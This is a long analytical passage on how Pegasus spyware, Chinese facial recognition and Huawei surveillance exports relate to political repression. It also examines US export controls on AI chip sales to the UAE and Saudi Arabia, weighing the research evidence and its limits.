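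How much NSO knows about its clients' targets also affects its leverage and its responsibility. On 2 December 2026 Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, alleged that the company had "full access" to what the previous Polish government collected by spying on him and other opposition politicians. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, notes that NSO did not respond and had rejected similar claims before. Amnesty's Elina Castillo Jiménez told Starks that NSO's internal documents show that the company runs the infrastructure for delivering the spyware and monitors customers' systems, but this does not prove that it reads the stolen messages. One of the Financial Times' anonymous sources said that Israeli intelligence often debriefed NSO employees returning from the Gulf, which Hulio denied. If the source is right, Israel gained information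 about its clients as well as goodwill from them.

### Blacklisting, lawsuits and American owners

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which bars American companies from selling to listed firms without a licence. The department said NSO had supplied foreign governments with spyware that they used against officials, journalists and others. NSO said it was "dismayed" and argued that its products helped American security by preventing terrorism and crime, as OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer* (2021) reports.

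WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 of its users in 2019. A jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025, the judge found that sum excessive and reduced it, but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

Meta went back to court against the Israeli spyware firm NSO in June 2026, saying it had disrupted new attempts by NSO to trick users into opening malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). In October the judge refused to hold NSO in contempt, finding the evidence too thin. Meta had relied on one engineer's statement about 23 suspicious accounts and withheld details for fear of teaching spyware companies how it detects them (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker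 in contempt*, 2026). The same federal court in California had dismissed a suit against NSO in September, brought by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation. The journalists plan to appeal.

By then NSO had changed hands. In 2025 a group of American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy it for several tens of millions of dollars, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. NSO had once borrowed roughly $500 million. The new chairman, David Friedman, was ambassador to Israel in President Trump's first term and helped design the Abraham Accords.

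Friedman wants to sell Pegasus to American police forces, which would require getting NSO off the Entity List. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, counts at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024. He also cites a Haaretz report that Netanyahu's office approached Washington directly on the company's behalf, without success. NSO was still on the list in June 2026. American ownership might eventually make the listing irrelevant, since it applies only to foreign companies. NSO says the Israeli defence ministry will continue to regulate it, which would leave Israel in control of its exports (Heise's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*).

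The American measures punished NSO rather than the governments that used its product, and they seem to have hurt the company more than any client was hurt by its own conduct. Saudi Arabia and the UAE went on to receive American AI chips.

### Repression and survival

Pegasus gave repressive governments access to the private messages of people they wanted to silence, including exiles in Canada, Turkey and Britain whom their police could not arrest. The evidence that it contributed to repression is therefore more direct than any evidence about American aid to Egypt, where nobody can link a specific tank to anyone's imprisonment.

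How much repression the Israeli spyware added is much less certain. The UAE had already jailed Mansoor in 2011, and in 2011 and 2012 someone attacked his devices with spyware from two European companies, FinFisher and Hacking Team. Firms from Canada to Italy have also sold hacking tools, according to a 2020 DW report. The UAE would probably have watched Mansoor without NSO, though perhaps less well. Arrests before and after the sales can't be compared because there are no reliable dates for the sales, and the governments that bought Pegasus were jailing critics anyway.

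The case offers even less evidence on whether spyware keeps rulers in power. MERIP's *The Military Industrial Backbone of Normalization* (2025) argues that the arms trade between Israel and its new Arab partners is entrenching the forces that crushed the 2011 uprisings. Its figures show that the trade grew, with Israeli defence exports rising by more than 55 per cent between 2020 and 2022, but they do not show that any ruler would have fallen without it.

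Spyware could protect a ruler from his relatives and officers, and SMEX reports that Gulf governments have used imported surveillance on members of their royal families. No one has shown that Pegasus uncovered a coup plot. Poland's experience with Pegasus is a poor guide to the Gulf because Polish voters could remove their government, which Saudi and Emirati citizens cannot do. The party whose government spied on Tusk lost power to him after the 2023 election, and prosecutors have now charged nine people over the use of Pegasus.

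The Gulf monarchies had also survived the uprisings of 2011 before any known sale of Pegasus in the region. Bahrain's monarchy came closest to falling, and Saudi troops and Emirati police came to its aid.

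## Chinese surveillance technology at home and abroad

Unlike Pegasus spyware, facial recognition can identify people in a crowd whom the police had never heard of. Chinese police forces have bought it on a huge scale, and Chinese companies sell it to dozens of other governments. China's government publishes many of its police contracts and companies advertise their foreign sales, so researchers can measure what happened before and after the purchases, which no one has been able to do for spyware.

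### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether the facial recognition systems that local Chinese police bought reduced protest. Among nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, they found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. In 2018, for instance, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest with a database of events extracted from news reports, which recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

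The study compares prefectures, which are usually a city and its surroundings, and finds that police forces bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, the police signed a little under one extra AI contract in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs.

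This buying pattern makes it hard to tell whether the AI worked. If police buy AI where people protest, the places with the most AI will tend to have the most protest, even if the AI prevents much of it.

Beraja and colleagues got around the problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't control. They gave a program 18 daily weather measures, such as thunder and visibility, along with data on whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. The program selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest, and used them to score how favourable each prefecture's weather had been to protest. The researchers then checked whether favourable weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought a lot of AI.

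The weather had less effect on unrest where the police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in the weather score was associated with a 0.92-standard-deviation rise in unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter less. Where the police had bought large amounts of both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather shrank by half or more. Cameras without AI did not reduce the effect, probably because no police force has enough staff to watch all the footage.

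The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the data are also compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The police also did not buy AI at random. A prefecture that buys a lot of it may be better run, or may pay more informers. The economists ruled out some of these explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks did not weaken the effect of the weather, and neither did a history of unrest. Accounting for police hiring changed little. Any remaining explanation would have to involve something that usually accompanied police AI, such as a bigger budget for secret policing.

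The study counts protests but not arrests. Police may have used the systems to find and detain organisers, or people may have stayed home because they expected the cameras to identify them.

The study also does not measure whether AI keeps the Communist Party in power, because most local protests do not threaten the Party's rule. The abstract says AI innovation "entrenches the regime", but the economists write in a footnote that they do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

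The police contracts also helped the companies that won them. After a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products over the next two years, a rise of almost half. Some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think access to government data, such as footage from street cameras, helped the companies improve their software. If so, policing in China has helped develop products that other governments now buy.

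### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a paper revised in April 2025, the same four economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, counted 1,636 international AI deals between 2008 and 2021. They began with sources that the political scientist Steven Feldstein had collected, then searched company websites and news reports. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies 215. Chinese companies sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies and American companies to 57.

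The economists divided the buyers using a standard score for political institutions. The 48 mature democracies among the 100 largest economies averaged 1.6 deals with Chinese companies and 2.4 with American ones. The other 52, which were autocracies and weak democracies, averaged 2.2 deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones.

These averages could simply reflect the greater wealth of mature democracies. To test for a political bias, the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced products that the same country exports, such as robots, and accounted for each buyer's distance and economic size. On this measure, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. Chinese aid to the buyers did not explain the difference. The American figure was close to zero, with a margin of error of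 about 15 points either way. Mature democracies still accounted for about half of China's deals.

American companies may have kept quiet about sales to repressive governments, which would hide a tilt toward autocracies in American exports. Beraja and colleagues reply that companies do advertise such deals, and they reproduce an American company's announcement of a sale to Kuwait. They also removed the United States from the comparison and found that China still stood out from the remaining exporters. This supports the finding about China but does not show whether American companies sold more to autocracies than they announced.

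The data also end in 2021, before the Gulf chip deals, and cover surveillance products rather than general compute, so they cannot show whether American exports still have no skew towards autocracies.

Autocracies and weak democracies tended to buy surveillance AI from China during periods of unrest. In a year when unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a purchase rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest. The economists found no such pattern among mature democracies, or for American surveillance AI. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose during unrest, but Chinese investment in construction did not.

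The evidence on timing is only just strong enough to distinguish from chance, and the measure of unrest is broad: it includes official investigations and public expressions of disapproval as well as protests. But if the pattern is real, the buyer's fears largely determine when a sale happens.

Beraja and colleagues found signs that the purchases were part of a wider crackdown. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell more in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The decline was about as large for purchases from American companies, although that estimate was less certain. The researchers think that governments tightening their control may buy the AI and weaken elections at the same time, and they do not claim that the AI caused the decline. The American result suggests that the buyer's intentions mattered more than where the product came from.

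The evidence on regime survival comes from only 44 countries. Of the 21 that bought more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the six transitions had been spread at random, the heavy buyers would have had one or none about 11 per cent of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out autocrats who fell and were replaced by other autocrats.

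### What Huawei sells

Huawei began marketing safe cities abroad in 2010. Carter and Carter cite a count of 700 cities in more than 100 countries by 2019, but BusinessLive's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019) reports more than 200 for the same year. The sources probably define a safe city differently.

In Africa a safe city typically includes 2,000 to 5,000 cameras connected to a command centre, according to ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes. Software can compare a face in the footage with identity registers, driving licences and telephone records. Police can therefore identify someone whose name they don't know, which the Guatemalan police could not do with their card index.

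Huawei also builds telephone and internet networks. These often contain devices that inspect the data passing through and can block websites or the services people use to get around blocks. Researchers cited by Carter and Carter found these Huawei devices in 72 countries, at least 18 of which had used them for censorship.

Some governments want people to know about their surveillance cameras. In February 2017, during a crisis in Cameroon's English-speaking regions, the main state newspaper announced on its front page a Huawei contract for 1,500 cameras and nine command centres. An announcement like this may frighten protesters before anyone installs a camera.

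Carter and Carter found that Huawei was no more likely to supply autocracies than democracies, after accounting for population, income and earlier Chinese aid. The surveillance AI trade, by contrast, tilts toward autocracies. This is probably because every government wants a cheap telephone network, but fearful governments have a stronger reason to buy facial recognition.

### Digital repression after Huawei's deals

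Carter and Carter examined whether governments that received Huawei equipment became more repressive online than they would otherwise have been. They used records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017, worth about $1.6 billion in total. Communications projects made up 90 per cent of the value.

Carter and Carter estimated how each autocracy that received Huawei equipment would have behaved without it, using autocracies that received none as a comparison. They measured how closely the recipient had followed changes in the other countries before its first large deal, then used those countries to predict what it would have done afterwards. If they predicted that a recipient's censorship score would rise by 0.1 and it actually rose by 0.5, the estimated effect of the deal would be 0.4. They also accounted for protests, coup attempts, elections and income, and repeated the analysis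 for democracies.

The scores come from V-Dem, a research project that surveys experts on each country. The table gives the estimated effects, with higher numbers meaning more repression. Each range covers five definitions of a recipient, with minimum deal values from $250,000 to $10 million.

| Form of digital repression | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking political websites (filtering) | 0.28 to 0.48 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
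| Shutting down the internet | 0.32 to 0.47 | −0.13 to −0.10 |
| Monitoring social media | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| Arrests for political posts | 0.13 to 0.21 | −0.25 to −0.09 |

The average autocracy scores 0.94 on filtering, about the same as Uganda in 2021, while the average democracy scores −1.28, about the same as Canada or Germany. The gap between them is 2.22. The estimated effect on filtering is 0.279 for deals of at least $250,000, or about 13 per cent of that gap, and 0.481 for deals of at least $10 million, or about 22 per cent.

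Carter and Carter estimate that Huawei's sales account for 20 to 25 per cent of the gap between autocracies and democracies in filtering, shutdowns and monitoring. For filtering, only the largest deals reach that range, so 13 to 22 per cent better summarises the average effect. Carter and Carter also report that the effects grew over time, reaching nearly 25 per cent for filtering after ten years. Even the higher figures imply that autocracies would censor far more than democracies without Huawei's sales.

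The results for democracies are mixed. Shutdowns and arrests did not increase, and filtering rose by only 3 to 6 per cent of the gap. The estimates for social media monitoring are closer to those for autocracies but too uncertain to distinguish clearly from zero, so they do not rule out an effect of Huawei's equipment on monitoring in democracies. An earlier, Africa-only version of the study found a possible small fall in human rights abuses in democracies, but Carter and Carter warned that this result was less consistent.

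Plans for a crackdown could explain both a government's purchase of surveillance AI and the repression that followed, a problem that also arises with arms deliveries after civil wars. This concern is serious because governments bought more surveillance AI in years of unrest. However, the effects in autocracies took a year or two to appear and then lasted or grew, which fits equipment that engineers must install better than it fits a sudden crackdown. Carter and Carter also found that larger deals mostly had larger effects, though not on arrests.

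Another weakness is that the scores record experts' opinions. An expert who reads that Huawei has arrived may assume that surveillance has increased. If experts reacted this way to any Chinese presence, scores should also have worsened after Chinese aid, weapons and loans, but Carter and Carter found that they did not. Experts could still be reacting to Huawei's name in particular. Scores from Freedom House, an American organisation, gave similar results, but they also depend on analysts' judgement.

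Secret contracts probably make the estimated effects too small. A Huawei contract in Mauritius, for instance, required the police to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked questions. If some countries in the comparison group had secretly bought Huawei equipment, they would look more like the known buyers. Secrecy also hides what each deal contained, so Carter and Carter had to use the deal's value as a rough guide and could not distinguish a facial recognition system from a telephone network of the same price.

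Carter and Carter found that the general spread of internet and telephone connections was not followed by more digital repression. But they had no data on Western surveillance products, so their study does not show that Chinese equipment is worse than a Western equivalent. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) reports that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia bought surveillance products from American, British, European and Israeli companies as well as Chinese ones.

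Huawei's equipment and the help that comes with it seem to matter more for repression than Chinese support in general. Carter and Carter found no increase in digital repression after other Chinese aid, arms or finance. They also cite Gehring, Kaplan and Wong (2019) as finding no evidence that Chinese engagement fuels civil conflict or state repression.

Some researchers think the danger has been exaggerated. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, accepts that some governments have abused Chinese surveillance systems but argues that other fears rest on untested assumptions. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis that uses data on protests and trade, argues that scholars substantially overstate China's export of digital repression.

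### Uganda

Yoweri Museveni has ruled Uganda since 1986. In 2014 China promised the capital, Kampala, surveillance equipment to "track illegal activity". The first system had 20 cameras at 10 points in the city. The record of the gift compares it with equipment that had improved "the efficiency of Uighur police" in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where China has since detained Uighurs on a massive scale.

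The best-known case of abuse began in 2018, when the security services started tracking Bobi Wine, a musician who had become Museveni's leading opponent. Police put spyware on his phone but could not make full use of it. According to a 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Carter and Carter, they turned to Huawei engineers who worked in the same office. The engineers helped them read Wine's encrypted messages, listen through his phone and follow his movements. The police then arrested him and dozens of his supporters, according to BusinessLive's account of the investigation.

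Huawei called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said its code of conduct forbids employees from compromising anyone's data or privacy. The Journal found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew about or approved the work.

If the Journal is right, the engineers helped the police do what they had failed to do with the spyware alone. Feldstein found that several governments struggled to use imported surveillance tools. Staff who stay to operate the equipment can overcome this problem, but their work may not appear in a contract or affect its price. A study that measures Huawei's involvement by the value of its deals could therefore miss the most important part of that involvement.

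In 2019 Uganda's security forces signed a $126 million contract with Huawei for a facial recognition system. The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala* quotes a police spokesman as saying the cameras were "already transforming modern-day policing". In November 2020 security forces killed dozens of people during protests over another arrest of opposition politician Bobi Wine, and Quartz reported that the government was using Huawei's facial recognition in the crackdown that followed.

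Ugandan law did little to prevent any of this. The 1995 constitution guarantees privacy, but Carter and Carter say the government ignored the laws that restricted it and passed others that expanded its powers. A 2010 law let it monitor private communications. Laws passed in 2011 and 2022 let it prosecute people for what they write online, with prison terms of up to ten years.

Frank Kisakye reports in a Ugandan newspaper that the campaign group Unwanted Witness claims the 2018 hacking of Wine's accounts led to mass arrests before and after the 2021 election. The hacking may have helped the police identify Wine's allies, but those arrests came more than two years later, and the government had many other reasons and ways to arrest opposition supporters. The hacking is much more clearly linked to the 2018 arrests.

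### Costa Rica and Zambia

Only three countries received more from Huawei than Costa Rica, one of Latin America's strongest democracies. Carter and Carter use its case to explain why the equipment had less effect in democracies.

In 2018 Costa Rica's new president, Carlos Alvarado, quietly created a unit that collected confidential personal data from other parts of the government. He later said it was meant to improve policy. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices, which no prosecutor in Uganda could have done to President Museveni and kept his job. Several senior Costa Rican officials resigned, the legislature held hearings, and Alvarado closed the unit.

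The example shows that Costa Rican institutions could stop a president from collecting personal data, but not that they stopped him from abusing Huawei equipment. The unit gathered records that other agencies already held, and Carter and Carter do not say that it used anything from Huawei.

Carter and Carter also found that democracies with active civil society groups, working courts and free media were less likely than other democracies to use Huawei's equipment for digital repression. Where these protections were weak, governments tended to monitor social media and shut down the internet rather than arrest people for posts. Carter and Carter describe these results as suggestions for later research.

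Zambia shows what can happen when the protections are weaker. Under its elected president, Edward Lungu, Huawei employees helped the security forces intercept journalists' encrypted messages and locate the journalists, according to the Journal. The police then arrested them. BusinessLive adds that the targets included bloggers who had criticised the president. Huawei's denial covered these allegations too.

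### African safe cities in 2026

Carter and Carter's data end in 2017, before many of the largest African systems were built. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a study of Chinese surveillance systems in 11 African countries, edited by Wairagala Wakabi and Tony Roberts. *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries* (Shinn, 2026) lists them as Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

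The 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion on these systems, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that Nigeria alone has spent more than $470 million on recognising faces and number plates. For comparison, all the Huawei projects in Carter and Carter's data, across 64 countries and 18 years, totalled $1.6 billion.

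The researchers concluded that governments often used systems sold for public safety against opposition parties, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists, according to the South China Morning Post. Shinn's summary describes a chilling effect on journalists and ordinary citizens. Wakabi said in *AI*, a CIVICUS interview published in April 2026, that African governments were using the systems to monitor dissent and consolidate control.

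The study cannot show how much repression the systems added, because it has no comparison group of countries without them. But it raises doubt about whether democratic institutions prevent abuse. According to ADF Magazine, the researchers found that none of the 11 countries gave citizens an adequate way to seek redress for errors or abuse, not even Mauritius and Senegal, which have long records of competitive elections. Democracies may be less likely to misuse the equipment but still offer little help to people whom cameras misidentify.

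### Survival and China's influence

Carter and Carter measured repression and left the question of whether rulers stay in power to later research. Digital repression might protect a ruler from popular revolts and elections, which have replaced coups as the main threat to autocrats in Africa. But they found no evidence that Huawei's equipment increased protest, and they did not establish whether the equipment reduced protest.

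Some rulers lost power despite having the equipment. Tunisia under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali was one of the leading recipients of Huawei's projects, but a popular uprising removed him in January 2011. Lungu lost Zambia's 2021 election to an opponent he had once jailed. Museveni is still in office, but he had already ruled for more than 30 years when the police began tracking Wine. Surveillance may still help a ruler, but these cases show that a government can use Chinese equipment against its critics without securing its hold on power.

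China's political gains from the sales are also hard to identify. Huawei is nominally private, but it receives large state subsidies, and a Chinese state bank offers buyers cheap loans. Carter and Carter found that large, poor countries with existing Chinese aid were the most likely to receive Huawei's projects. This pattern is at least as consistent with seeking customers as with seeking allies against the United States. Uganda did not have to choose one patron. It also received American military aid for years because its troops were fighting Islamist militants in Somalia.

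A government that cannot run its surveillance system without Huawei's engineers depends on China for expertise as well as spare parts. Beijing could in principle use this dependence as leverage, as Israel did when the Saudi Pegasus licence expired. But China has less reason than a democracy to withdraw the engineers because of repression, and none of the researchers who studied these sales describes it doing so.

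China's support for foreign police also goes beyond equipment. The Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025) covers China's sales of surveillance technology and its other help in controlling populations. In October 2026 the centre's researchers published a study of the police training facilities China is building in developing countries.

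## American AI chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Huawei sells foreign police forces cameras and software to search the footage. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, by contrast, have mainly bought general-purpose chips from American companies, and Washington could block any shipment or attach conditions to it. In July 2026 the Commerce Department gave up much of that control over sales to the UAE.

### Licences and the break with Huawei

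The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive goods American companies may send abroad. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later, partly because Chinese companies could get the same chips through other countries. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS would now normally refuse sales to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo. Sellers to the UAE and Saudi Arabia also needed licences, but the rule for them did not presume refusal.

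This gave Washington leverage over G42, the Emirati state-run AI company, which wanted American chips but used Huawei equipment. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and G42 removed the Huawei equipment to secure the deal, according to The Next Web. G42 changed suppliers to get something it could not easily buy elsewhere, much as Egypt gave up its Russian fighter aircraft under the threat of sanctions. The State Department was still uneasy about chip sales in 2025, possibly because of G42's reported ties to Huawei, according to Just Security.

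In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave most exporters until 15 May to comply. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) lists its main parts. Sellers would need a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. BIS would also control exports of the weights of "closed" models, which developers do not publish, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Data-centre operators could get general approval if they met security standards. Just Security describes a tier system that limited how many chips many countries, including the UAE, could get.

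The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to comply and on the eve of the president's visit to the Gulf. Sellers to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences, so the withdrawal alone did not get either country any chips. The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, and according to the Federal Register, BIS was still enforcing it in July 2026, but only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in China or other embargoed countries. A new rule in November 2026 restored the earlier requirements, which applied to particular groups of countries.

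### Announced, licensed and delivered chips

During Trump's visit, the UAE unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. *Does the Nvidia turmoil spell trouble for the Gulf's AI ambitions?* (Hancock, 2026) describes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies, as the centre of the plan. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, signed its own agreements. *U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs* values the sales to both countries at tens of billions of dollars and names Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm among the American partners.

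The two governments were also negotiating how many chips the UAE could import. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported a draft agreement that would allow 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest.

The first licences under the agreement came in October 2025 and went to American customers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) puts their value at several billion dollars and names Oracle as one of the buyers. G42 received no licences in that round. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, it was still promising "gold-standard" security against diversion to China while its own applications were pending.

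In November 2025, during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips. Earlier on the day of the approval, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

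| | G42 (UAE) | Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or sought | 100,000 chips a year | 600,000 chips over three years |
| Licensed in November 2025 | up to 35,000 | up to 35,000 |
| Known deliveries | a "first batch" of unstated size by July 2026 | at least some in December 2025 |

Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. At that rate the five-gigawatt campus would need about 1.75 million chips, and G42's licence covered 2 per cent of them. Humain's licence covered about 6 per cent of the 600,000 chips it had announced that morning.

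Humain's next announcement was smaller. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced plans to install about 27,000 chips using up to 84 megawatts, beginning that quarter, with larger deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, so not all chips installed in Saudi Arabia are for the Saudi government. Under the draft UAE deal, four in five chips would have gone to American companies.

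Even small deliveries could help a security service, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Humain's Blackwell chips already run some Saudi government services, according to reports that Just Security cites, though nothing connects those services to policing.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups that determine which goods need a licence. In July 2026 it moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which flag concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and into group A:5, which includes close American allies such as Japan and South Korea. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate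 their limits on weapons-related goods.

Buyers in group A:5 countries are eligible for License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets exporters ship to them without applying to BIS each time, provided the exporters meet set conditions, keep records and report the export. The exception covers some military items, satellites, and equipment for oil production and civil nuclear power. Separately, leaving group D:4 freed the UAE's longer-range drone programmes from restrictions on American parts and technical help.

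AI chips follow a separate rule. The UAE's move to A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept it and exempted only approved buyers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses this limit, and Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects press accounts that described military goods and chips as simply licence-free. The exemption applies only if every final user of the chips is on the approved list, so a private Emirati company outside it still needs a licence.

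| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under the exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | yes | yes | none |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | yes | no | 6 April 2027, unless BIS extends it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | yes | yes | none |
| Other companies | only after approval | only after approval | – |

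The UAE government's approval has no end date and excludes no agency by name, so it appears to cover the police and intelligence services as well as hospitals and schools. G42's approval lapses in April 2027 unless the company becomes American or BIS approves it again. The government's approval does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, but this matters less because agencies can use G42, which has its own approval.

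An Emirati company can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS also promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi.

BIS expects the rule to eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. But each application had given officials from different departments a chance to object. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the rule would leave no room for debate within the administration.

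### The administration's reasons

The Commerce Department began the rule by writing that the two countries had worked together for decades against Iran and its allies Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis, and that the UAE had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the chip access as a reward for this help. The Biden administration had already named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, so the closer military relationship did not begin with the war or with Trump.

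The department also pointed to trade and investment. The UAE is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, and in May 2025 it agreed to match its investments in AI infrastructure at home with investments in the United States. The UAE reaffirmed that commitment when the rule came out, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

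Finally, the department argued that the UAE could be trusted to keep American technology from leaking. The country runs its own export control system, and a BIS officer stationed there works with local authorities. In March 2026 American and Emirati officials had reviewed a set of controls that G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment, and the State Department acknowledged "progress" in building it. They also discussed a "common operating picture", usually a display that shows several parties the same information. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the American side as offering continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

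Some independent analysts see the sales as sound diplomacy. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), a Middle East Institute memo, treats the November approvals as part of a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy". Gulf officials describe the relationship in similar terms. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who helps run the Emirati council on AI, calls technology a platform for "stability, economic resilience, and long-term cooperation" in Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

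### What the licence conditions protected

The conditions that officials have described dealt mainly with China. When the Commerce Department approved the November sales, it imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements", mainly to prevent diversion. A buyer could divert chips by reselling them to China, or by keeping them in Abu Dhabi and renting computing time over the internet to a Chinese company. Counting the chips in a building can detect resale but not rental, so controlling rental requires rules about customers.

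Security requirements can also protect American models from theft. If an American company runs its best model on servers in the Gulf, an intruder or a disloyal employee could steal the copy of the weights stored there. Just Security warns that the weights may now be harder to protect, because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf than it had under the licences.

None of the publicly known conditions concerned how either government treats its own citizens. The licences are not public, so they could include such a condition, but neither Commerce nor the buyers have mentioned one. Commerce used the licences to seek investment as well as security, pressing the UAE about its pledges before approving the chips.

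The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons*, published in 2020, extended human rights considerations to licence applications for almost every kind of controlled item, not just police equipment. An official reviewing a chip sale to an Emirati ministry could therefore have asked whether the ministry would use the chips to monitor critics, and could have refused the sale or limited the permitted uses. Since July, the ministry has not needed a licence for the chips, so the official has no application to review.

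The exception now covers some police equipment in the "crime control" category, but its terms in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, exclude secret listening devices, restraints, instruments of torture and encryption items. Sellers of those goods to Emirati agencies must therefore use another exception or apply for a licence. General-purpose AI chips are not among the excluded goods, although with suitable software they can analyse recordings from listening devices.

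Some protection against diversion also remained after July. Approved buyers must still obey BIS rules about particular users and uses, including the rule against supplying Chinese-owned companies abroad. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026, after questions about Chinese companies buying chips through countries such as Malaysia, BIS reminded exporters that this rule had applied since 2023. But the limits on renting compute to Chinese customers lapsed with the licences.

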